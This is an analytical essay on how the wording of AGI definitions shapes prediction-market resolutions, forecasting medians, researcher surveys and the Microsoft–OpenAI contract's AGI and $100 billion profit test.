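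*Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Kalshi found Cardi B's appearance too ambiguous to classify as a performance or not. Kalshi settled the market at the last price before it had paused trading, paying 26 cents per Yes contract and 74 cents per No contract. Polymarket's contract resolved to Yes, which made each Yes contract provisionally worth a dollar, but somebody disputed the result, and a final decision was due on February 11. One of Kalshi's Yes holders complained to the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and asked for $3,700.

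Kalshi could treat an ambiguous statement about AGI the same way. If the last price were 15 cents, holders of Yes would receive 15 cents per contract, so traders' own guess about the outcome would determine the payout.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

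His other remarks were more careful. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had arrived in bits and pieces. He said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model if people wanted to. Gizmodo quotes his guess that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time".

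Brockman also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026). But he left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, which was the question that mattered to traders. Brockman didn't answer yes or no. He said the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this account from the technology site The New Stack.

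The argument for Yes is stronger under Polymarket's rule than under the other two. Brockman, as OpenAI's president speaking at the company's own launch briefing, is surely an official representative. Axios wrote that he "personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI", and the headline in The Next Web went further. Traders who had bet on Yes could cite both articles as credible reporting of an announcement.

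Still, No seems the better answer. Announcing something for a company means committing the company to it, and Brockman spoke for himself, told people to make up their own minds, and passed up a direct invitation to make the claim official. There wasn't much consensus in the reporting either, since Axios also reported the milder claim that people could eventually see Astra as the arrival of AGI.

Polymarket has tended to read its rules narrowly in disputes. When US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, the US government announced that it would "run the country". A market on whether the United States would invade still resolved to No, because the rules required an attempt to establish control over territory and that didn't seem to be the aim. The dispute over Zelenskyy's suit also ended in No, despite the press reports. These cases don't bind the voters, but they suggest that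 a dramatic phrase and a few headlines would not be enough for an AGI market to resolve to Yes.

A Yes resolution is harder to defend under Kalshi's rule on OpenAI, because the rule names OpenAI as the only source. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces the model as "A new generation of intelligence", which is not a claim to have attained AGI. To resolve the market to Yes, a Kalshi employee would have to find a clearer statement in something OpenAI had published or decide that the briefing was enough. A trader could reasonably argue that the briefing counts, because companies can speak only through people and few people have more authority to speak for OpenAI than its president. The rule is one sentence long and doesn't cover whether a statement by the president counts as a statement by OpenAI.

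The case for No is clearest under the any-company rule. "Welcome to the AGI era" doesn't state that any company has achieved anything. "We're there" comes closer, but a reader has to infer what "we" and "there" refer to. The statement that OpenAI "has reached AGI" fits the rule best, but it is a reporter's summary of what Brockman believes. Axios is a listed source, but listed sources can only confirm an explicit announcement, not replace one. If Kalshi opened this market after September 3, the remarks also came too early to count.

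A looser rule could have led to a Yes resolution. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, which resolved to No in August 2025, counted "statements from key executives" among OpenAI's official communications. If a market on Astra had used the same wording, there would have been a strong case for counting Brockman's personal view, although his refusal to call it a formal declaration would still have caused an argument.

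There is no known record of how any of the three markets moved after the briefing or whether any has settled. On June 3, the Polymarket contract stood at 12%. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, showed 504 traders and a total volume of $78,000 that month, so even a sharp move in September might have reflected only a few people's reading of Brockman's words.

On September 9, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a similar claim by Huang, whose company makes most of the chips used to train AI. Nvidia is publicly traded, so it qualifies under Kalshi's any-company rule. But the rule requires a statement that Nvidia has achieved AGI, and a statement that AGI exists doesn't meet that requirement. Huang's claim doesn't affect the two markets about OpenAI.

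### Reasons to announce, and reasons not to

A company can keep quiet about having AGI or announce it without having it, depending on what the company stands to gain.

Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman used it as one. A launch gets more attention if it might be a historic event, and that attention may attract customers, recruits and investors. But Siegler also expects such talk to feed the public backlash against AI. A company that says its machines match human beings may face harder questions from regulators, and people can point to that claim whenever its product fails at something simple.

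OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments once it was judged to have reached AGI. An amendment on April 27, 2026 changed OpenAI's incentives by making the payments run through 2030 regardless of any such judgment. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" came 129 days after the amendment, and that OpenAI had confirmed in June that it had confidentially filed to go public. The newsletter declines to infer a motive from the dates.

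That restraint is sensible, because the amendment could have made OpenAI either more or less likely to announce AGI. It removed a large financial reward for a formal declaration, but it also made casual talk about AGI much safer, since a remark at a briefing could no longer start a dispute over what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Both changes favour the kind of statement Brockman made, which attracted attention without committing the company to anything. The planned share sale probably favours it too, because excitement helps to sell shares, and a personal feeling is easier to defend than a declaration if investors later challenge the company's factual claims.

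While the old agreement was still in force, one Manifold trader objected that *Will OpenAI hint at … or claim to have AGI* could resolve to Yes merely because executives wanted to get out of the Microsoft contract. The question's creator had chosen the contract as a sign of what OpenAI really believed, but the money at stake gave OpenAI a reason to act as if it had AGI even if it didn't believe so.

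An executive could also settle a market deliberately with a single sentence, though nothing suggests that Brockman had a market in mind. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, once ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words because people had bet on which words the company would use. He described this as trolling. Astral Codex Ten puts the size of that market at about $50,000, less than the volume of Polymarket's OpenAI contract in June.

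Employees may know about an announcement in advance, which would let them profit from it even if they can't influence it. According to The Information, companies have been rushing to stop their staff from betting with confidential information. Kalshi bans anyone with important non-public information, as well as employees of the listed sources, from trading in its any-company market. Insider trading would make the price a better guide to what a company will say, at the expense of other traders, but not to what the company's system can do.

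### Is an announcement still evidence?

One argument for these markets is that a company's announcement is useful, though imperfect, evidence of AGI. The company knows its own system better than outsiders do, and if it makes a false claim, customers and researchers can try the model within days and say so. The Information suggests that bets on AI, including those on an OpenAI announcement, may indicate what people who follow the field expect.

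The reply is right as far as it goes, and a little arithmetic shows how far that is. The chance of an announcement is

P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI).

Suppose a company has a 40% chance of having AGI by the deadline, and would announce AGI 30% of the time if it had it and 5% of the time if it didn't. The chance of an announcement is then 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.15, so the contract should cost about 15 cents. If the company does announce AGI, the chance that it has AGI is 0.12 ÷ 0.15, or 80%. The table keeps the 40% fixed and changes only the company's willingness to announce AGI. All the figures are invented.

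| Company's attitude | Announces if it has AGI | Announces if it doesn't | Chance of an announcement | Chance it has AGI, given an announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Twice as willing in both cases | 60% | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Willing to exaggerate | 60% | 30% | 42% | 57% |

The price nearly triples from the first row to the last, but the company's technology is no more likely to be AGI, so the rise does not reflect progress in AI. The announcement still raises the chance of AGI above 40% in every row. The size of that increase depends on how much more likely a company with AGI is to make the announcement than a company without it. The ratio is six to one in the first two rows and only two to one in the last.

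Brockman's remarks probably belong near the bottom of the table. They had few consequences for OpenAI, and he could later describe them as a personal impression. As TechRepublic noted, the launch materials also left out results on GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work, so outsiders had less to check the remarks against.

A formal statement in a securities filing would be much better evidence, because a company could face legal trouble if it were false. Kalshi comes closer to that standard by requiring an explicit, official announcement in its any-company market. But it loses some of the benefit by accepting the announcement from almost any company, including one with a weak system and little reputation to lose.

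The absence of an announcement is even weaker evidence. If the deadline passes without one, the chance that the cautious company in the first row has AGI falls only from 40% to about 33% (0.28 ÷ 0.85), because a company that cautious would usually say nothing even if it had AGI.

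## How the wording changes the predicted date

On June 3, 2026, Polymarket traders gave OpenAI a 12% chance of announcing AGI before the end of the year. That same month, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the first "weakly general" system, which has to pass four fairly easy tests, would arrive by November 11. They gave the same chance that a system would pass the strong question's four harder tests by March 2029. These forecasts are compatible because they are about different events, but a headline could present any of them as the chance of AGI.

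### Metaculus medians since 2024

Metaculus forecasters at first predicted much later dates for AGI than they do now. In 2023 the median date for the weak question was January 2026, about 25 years sooner than the median date in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Sarma and colleagues put the site's 2020 median for AGI at about 2070, but the strong question had different criteria then.

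The table gives the medians from late 2024 onwards. The first row comes from an undated copy that shows fewer forecasters than the January 2025 copy, so it is probably older.

| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably late 2024 | October 21, 2027 | July 31, 2032 | Metaculus |
| January 2025 | December 11, 2026 | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | April 4, 2030 | Metaculus |
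| October 2025 | August 15, 2027 | October 2033 | Metaculus |
| February 26, 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 15, 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |

The latest median dates are earlier than those of late 2024, by seven weeks on the weak question and 21 months on the strong one. Both medians moved later for a year or more after early 2025 while AI models kept improving, but forecasters were unusually optimistic in early 2025. The October 2025 median was two months earlier than the late 2024 median on the weak question and 14 months later on the strong one.

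### Why the dates moved later

Part of the shift needs no change of opinion about AI. In January 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the weak question's system would arrive by September 10, 2025, and a 75% chance that it would arrive by October 5, 2029. Suppose a forecaster held exactly those views and learned nothing afterwards except that September 10 had passed without a qualifying system. The remaining 75% of the probability then covers all the possibilities, so the new median falls where the old forecast reached

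0.25 + 0.75 ÷ 2 = 0.625, or 62.5%.

That is halfway between the old 50% and 75% points, which linear interpolation puts at May 2028. The date would really be somewhat earlier, perhaps late 2027, because forecasters put more probability on the nearer years. The actual median in October 2025 was August 2027. The passage of time alone can therefore explain the whole shift on the weak question that year, and forecasters may even have become slightly more optimistic about an early date.

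The passing of dates without AGI can't fully explain why the strong question's median moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to October 2033 in October 2025. In February, forecasters put only a 25% probability on dates before October 10, 2026, so they had put much less than that on dates that had passed by October 2025. If it was 10%, the same calculation would move the median to late 2031 at most.

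Real doubt about progress best explains the rest. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) reports that the strong median moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, and thinks this reflected the mood in the industry. Developers had trained models to reason about mathematics and code, where software can check the answers. They had hoped the skill would carry over to messier work such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. Much of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models longer to think, which costs money every time someone uses them. Wiblin was not very confident in this explanation, but it fits the timing.

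It also fits the reversal. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says that by July he had shortened his own forecast by about a year. AI agents had become useful sooner than he expected, and new evidence suggested that longer thinking was not making AI more expensive relative to human workers. The strong median moved more than two years earlier between June and the latest copy.

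Three other explanations fit less well:

- **Nobody attempts the tests.** This is a good reason for a late date, but it was just as true in early 2025, when the medians were low. Nobody is known to have run the two-hour conversation test with expert judges since then, yet the strong median has fallen.
- **Forecasters discovered the fine print.** A forecaster who reads the conditions for the first time might well move to a later date, but would have no reason to move back a year later.
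- **Robots improved slowly.** This would affect only the strong question, so the gap between the two medians should have grown. It did grow, from nearly five years in late 2024 to just over six in October 2025, so robotics may have contributed. But the gap then shrank to about three years, although no robot is known to have assembled the model car.

All three could still make the dates later than they would otherwise be, even if they don't explain why the dates moved.

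The doubts of 2025 now look mistaken, at least about the short term. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that nearly everyone except company leaders expected too little progress. That doesn't show whose AGI date is right. In a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's progress about as well as people who expected it later.

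### Do forecasters read the conditions?

Forecasters have disagreed about whether people read a question's fine print. In one online discussion, a participant wondered how many people had read it for the weak AGI question. Another suspected that most regular Metaculus members were used to checking how a question's criteria differ from its intent, and considered the Atari game an important part of the definition. The Manifold trader who cited the game when betting against weak AGI had clearly read the rules.

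It is harder to tell whether forecasters as a group pay attention to the rules. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the strong question lists eight "key factors" that might change the date, including a war over Taiwan, government regulation and a collapse in funding for AI companies. The list doesn't include the model car, the conversation test or the exam scores. This is only weak evidence that forecasters overlook the rules, since people who know them well could still think that a war matters more.

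The Montezuma's Revenge requirement by itself probably didn't keep the weak question's median date in late 2026 or 2027. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks only about the game and sets a limit of 30 minutes, while the weak question allows 100 hours. Around May 2025, its 61 forecasters had a median of January 29, 2026, well before any median for the weak question that year. A specialised program could satisfy the narrower question, though, so forecasters on the weak question may have been allowing for the difficulty of getting one system to do everything.

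### Two definitions, 69 years apart

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers given in October 2023 by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

Some participants forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions cover what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it, and exclude jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself a qualification.

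| | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance by, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) makes little sense if participants took the definitions literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap could arise without any participant contradicting themselves.

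Grace and colleagues don't know why participants predicted a later date for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for FAOL, participants also had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may make full automation seem more distant than thinking about "tasks" does. Some people probably also pictured employers replacing their staff, despite the instructions. A contributor to *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that FAOL should come only slightly later than HLMI, and allowed time for adoption even though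 the definition excludes it.

The form of the question also changed the predicted date. Some participants gave the year by which they thought HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others, given the same definition of HLMI, estimated its probability by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest, because the survey took place before AI models could reliably do much work on their own. In a July 2025 reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", but none are known to have appeared.

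A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a similar date. Conducted in April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Participants forecast when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert expected this in 2050, while superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, expected it in 2047.

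In most respects this definition is easier to meet than HLMI, which includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the experts gave a slightly later date than researchers did in 2023, so the choice of respondents can matter as much as the definition. The panel may also have been too cautious. It expected AI to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

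### Measuring effects instead of abilities

Another approach defines the milestone by AI's effects on the world. Sarma and colleagues separate the existence of a capability from its use in products and its effects on society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, based its published AGI forecasts on an adversarial Turing test, which led to an argument about alternatives. Nuño Sempere, one of its members, had pointed out that judges might still find ways to recognise an AI long after AI had transformed the economy. A reader added that a system could also pass the test but change little because of regulation or high costs. The reader preferred economic growth as a measure because statisticians publish it every year, so forecasters can check their predictions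 as they go. The objection was that growth would probably lag behind the most advanced systems, including dangerous ones.

The lag between AGI and its economic effects could be long. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into industry-wide productivity gains, although software spreads much faster. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Some definitions of "transformative AI" require economic growth to increase tenfold, to about 30% a year if normal world growth is 3%. The median Metaculus forecast for world growth five years after AGI, based on only 35 forecasters, is 7.41%. If that forecast is right, AGI could exist for years without meeting the 30% criterion.

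Growth could also fall if AI overpowered humanity and took resources for its own purposes. Barnett, the strong question's author, tried to allow for this with a question about the first year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of every previous year's. At 2% annual growth, energy use takes more than 13 years to rise by 30%, so a jump that large in one year would mean something extraordinary had happened. But a very cheap new source of energy might also cause such a jump, and the question would never detect an AI that did most office work efficiently.

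Economists can also leave out AGI and ask about the economic effects of AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put such questions to five groups, from academic economists to employees of AI companies, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. These forecasts are probably more useful than any date for AGI to someone planning a pension system or a training programme.

### Before quoting an AGI date

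Some predicted dates for AGI come without a definition, and others are for something narrower than AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". The report grades its own predictions each year, but Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this one has no definition to grade it by. Lee sets the prediction beside a 2028 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, but that date is for an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up.

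Even careful summaries get definitions wrong, so it is safer to rely on the original source. Sarma and colleagues attach the 2047 date to machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower standard than the survey's "every task better and more cheaply". They also write that full automation of labor (FAOL) requires economic deployment, which the survey told respondents to disregard. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its own criterion inconsistently, as the 90th percentile of professionals in the main text and as "top human performance" in a footnote.

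The predicted date also depends on what the forecast assumes. The institute's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the probability of AGI reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). Interpolating between the experts' median conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 puts that date at roughly 2057.

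A Metaculus date should also be quoted with the day it was read, because the strong median moved seven months earlier in the 17 days before March 15, 2026. Quoting the range is better still. In the latest copy, the middle half of the strong forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036, with a one-in-four chance of an earlier date and the same chance of a later one.

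## The Microsoft–OpenAI clause and the $100 billion test

From 2019 to 2025, Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. From 2023, the test for AGI reportedly included a profit threshold of about $100 billion.

### Why the licence excluded AGI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2017 its founders had concluded that AGI would take more money than donors would give, and in March 2019 they set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could accept investment. Microsoft put in $1 billion that July. In return it received a share of future profits and, under a second agreement, an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year. These details come from FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

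The nonprofit existed to make AGI benefit everyone, which would be difficult if a single investor held the commercial rights to it. OpenAI therefore offered to license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies", according to a 2019 announcement that Willison quotes. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the clause was meant to prevent the commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI capabilities.

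The Information reports that Microsoft executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft probably accepted such loose wording because it thought it was giving up little, and neither side had much reason to spend weeks negotiating the definition of an event it didn't expect.

The 2019 contract stayed private until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in Musk's trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". The change rules out counting a collection of narrow programs as AGI but leaves the other gaps in the wording.

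The profit test is harder to check because it reportedly entered the agreement in a 2023 amendment whose text is not known to be public. The account below relies on journalists' descriptions of documents and on unnamed sources, although the trial has since confirmed much of the arithmetic behind the test.

### How capped profits reached $100 billion

OpenAI LP capped its investors' returns, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds. The University of Michigan, for example, invested $20 million and could receive up to $2 billion, according to Particle's *Court Filing Shows Michigan's Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet Targeted $2 Billion* (2026).

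Microsoft invested three times before the end of January 2023, and each investment had its own cap. The amounts in the table come from the court order, and the multiples are calculated from those amounts.

| Date | Invested | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |
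| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 |

Microsoft's $92 billion therefore makes up most of the reported $100 billion. Michigan's cap adds $2 billion. The nonprofit also counted as an investor, because it had contributed intellectual property valued at $60.8 million, and its cap was $6.08 billion. The three amounts total almost exactly $100 billion, but this is probably a coincidence, since other early backers had caps too. Nobody is known to have published the full breakdown.

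David Schizer, a law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, said that under the 2023 terms OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors their maximum, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). OpenAI's own witness had put the cap "north of $250 billion". The $100 billion figure may cover only some investors, because The Information's report referred to the "earliest" ones. If a court had decided that the test covered all investors, OpenAI would have needed a system nearly three times as profitable.

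The caps also moved. The $60 billion maximum on Microsoft's third investment was due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. If the first increase took effect that month, Microsoft's total went from $92 billion to $104 billion, and by January 2030 it would have reached

$32 billion + $60 billion × 1.2⁶ ≈ $211 billion.

Luciano-Adams describes the increase as applying to the whole $92 billion, which would have made the total grow even faster. It is unclear whether the AGI threshold rose with the caps. If it did, a system just profitable enough to count as AGI one December could have fallen short in January without getting any worse.

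### Two ways to reach AGI

In December 2024, The Information reported that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors. It cited documents OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the report slightly differently, treating the profit figure as an addition to the Charter's test. On that reading, a system would have to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to earn that profit.

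Wired described two separate findings in mid-2025 and reported the contract's name for the second, "sufficient AGI".

| | AGI | Sufficient AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The Charter definition | A system able to generate the investors' maximum profits |
| Who decides | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement |
| What Microsoft could do if it disagreed | Sue | Withhold its agreement |
| What Microsoft would reportedly lose | The AGI system and income from it, but not earlier technology | Access to OpenAI's new models |

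The two losses overlap, and the reports don't fully explain how they relate. One plausible reading is that Microsoft would have lost the particular system the board declared to be AGI, while a finding of sufficient AGI would have ended its claim to whatever OpenAI built next.

Other accounts suggest that Microsoft would have lost much less if the board had declared AGI. A source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Musk's lawyer told the court that the 2023 deal had expanded Microsoft's access to include AGI. But in June 2025 The Information wrote that Microsoft had access through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that the company's AI could outsmart humans. The later account of the risk seems more likely to be right, because Microsoft was by then fighting hard to remove the clause and would have had little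 reason to if its access had been safe. The two companies may also have been arguing about access after 2030.

Microsoft also had less freedom than most licensees to replace the technology it might lose. The contract reportedly barred it from building its own AGI until 2030 (The Decoder, *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*). A declaration of AGI in 2027, for example, could have left Microsoft with OpenAI's older models and unable to develop an equivalent to the new one for three years. No report explains whether the bar would have stayed in force after a declaration.

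### What the figure meant

The $100 billion was a cumulative total of what investors could ever receive, so a business that made $10 billion a year would have reached it in ten years. Many people mistook it for annual profit. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* (2024) made that assumption, while acknowledging that its author couldn't access the original article.

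Thurrott also assumed that OpenAI had to have already made the $100 billion, and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever" because the company had never turned a profit. The reported wording requires only the ability to generate the money, so OpenAI could have argued that a new model was sufficient AGI in the week it finished training, before the model had earned anything.

The difference greatly affected when OpenAI could meet the test. The company did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, so it could hardly have met a test based on money already earned before the 2030s. But it could in principle have met a test of ability at any time, if it had a convincing enough forecast.

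A third mistake is to treat the caps as predictions. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* calls the $92 billion a projected return, but it was the most Microsoft could receive on its $13 billion investment. When Musk's lawyer wrote the number up in court, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told him to write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" Microsoft's actual receipts were far smaller. According to GeekWire, Michael Wetter, who leads Microsoft's corporate development, testified that the partnership had brought in about $9.5 billion of direct revenue, before costs, by March 2025.

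None of the reports mentions a time limit. Without one, a product that earns $2 billion a year would meet the $100 billion test after 50 years. Presumably nobody at either company meant that to count, and a judge might have inferred a reasonable period, but five years and fifteen years are both reasonable and would give very different answers.

### Two products, four verdicts

Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does most paid work better than people, however one measures work. The system brings in $201 billion a year and costs $200 billion to run, leaving $1 billion of profit. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) It meets the Charter definition, but at that rate it would take a century to make $100 billion in profit.

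Whether the system has the ability to earn the money depends on why its price is so low. If OpenAI has chosen a low price so that more people can afford the system, it could charge 10% more, keep nearly all its customers and make about $21 billion a year. It would then reach $100 billion in five years, so the system arguably counts as sufficient AGI already. But if three competitors sell systems that are just as good, customers would switch to them after a 10% increase, and the same software would lack the ability to earn the money.

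Suppose OpenAI sells a program that can only choose which advertisement to show each visitor to a website. It makes $12 billion in profit a year, so its total profit passes $100 billion in the ninth year. The program fails the Charter definition, but it would pass if profit were the only test, perhaps as soon as OpenAI could show that the business would last.

| | Charter definition | $100 billion already earned | Able to earn $100 billion | Charter definition and ability |
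|---|---|---|---|---|
| General system, cheap by choice | Met | Not met | Probably met | Probably met |
| General system, cheap because of competitors | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Advertising program | Not met | Met in the ninth year | Met | Not met |

The last column follows The Decoder's description, in which the profit figure is added to the Charter's test. Requiring both tests prevents the advertising program from being a false positive, but the general system with strong competitors is still a false negative, as it is under any version of the profit test. That second case is more realistic, since several companies now sell models of similar ability and prices have been falling quickly.

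### Is profit a sensible test?

The best argument for the profit figure is that it suits the purpose of the contract. Microsoft had taken a large risk on a small laboratory, and under the 2019 wording OpenAI's board could have taken Microsoft's money, declared AGI and kept the next model. OpenAI couldn't easily do that if it first had to show that the model could earn enough to pay investors everything they were owed. Here "sufficient" seems to mean enough to pay the investors, and a company that can do that has a fair claim to stop sharing its technology with them.

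The columnist Matt Levine imagined almost this outcome in 2023. In his story, which Willison quotes, OpenAI builds a superintelligence, writes its investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to working for humanity. A profit test would have ensured that OpenAI could afford to pay that return.

A sum of money also looks easier to verify than intelligence, since accountants routinely measure profit and courts are used to reading their reports. Thurrott objected that the companies could have tied their partnership explicitly to profits "instead of pretending" to tie it to AGI. That is a fair complaint about the name, but the name came from an existing clause, and changing that clause's test was probably easier than negotiating a new clause.

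The argument from accounting is weaker than it looks, because auditors can check how much OpenAI earned last year but not how much a new model is able to earn over its lifetime, which depends on future prices, costs and competitors. Because the test refers to the "ability" to earn the money, OpenAI wouldn't have to wait ten years for it to arrive. But the test then depends on a forecast instead of an audited number, and the two sides would have hired opposing experts to dispute that forecast.

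Profit depends on a company's position in its market as well as on what its system can do. Suppose the sellers of general-purpose AI together make $400 billion in profit over the next decade. A company with 30% of those profits would make $120 billion and pass the test, while one with 20% would make $80 billion and fail, even if their systems were equally capable. The first company might have earned more because it had a better sales team or started earlier.

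Microsoft could affect the result too. It supplied the cloud computing that OpenAI's models ran on, which was one of OpenAI's main costs. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* mentions that Microsoft had lowered the price. Microsoft also took 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Thurrott. Nothing suggests that it set either figure with the AGI test in mind, but it is awkward for one party to a contract to have so much influence over whether the other meets the conditions.

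The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a 2018 term sheet in which OpenAI warned investors that it might never make a profit, had no obligation to do so and could put all its cash into research. If the test had counted only profit already earned, OpenAI itself could have delayed reaching AGI under the contract for as long as it liked by spending more. Testing for the ability to make a profit avoids this problem, which is perhaps the strongest reason for the wording.

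In the same term sheet, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. If that is right, profit is an odd test for AGI, because an AI powerful enough to make most goods very cheap might earn its owner less than a weaker system sold at a high price.

On balance, the profit figure was a reasonable condition for ending a licence but a poor definition of AGI. It protected Microsoft against a hasty declaration and gave both companies a rough idea of how much was at stake. Someone who learned that OpenAI had met it would know that the company had a very valuable product, but not what the product could do.

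### Early for OpenAI, late for Microsoft

OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early. If the declaration stood, it could keep its best models from Microsoft, which was also a competitor, and look for better terms elsewhere. Microsoft was better off if OpenAI declared AGI late or never.

Microsoft's interests as an investor were less simple. It wanted OpenAI to make large profits because it would receive a share of them, up to a maximum. Once it reached that maximum, its right to use OpenAI's technology would be the most valuable part of the deal it still had. The profit test would have threatened that right at about the time the payments stopped, or even before they arrived, because the test required only the ability to generate the profits.

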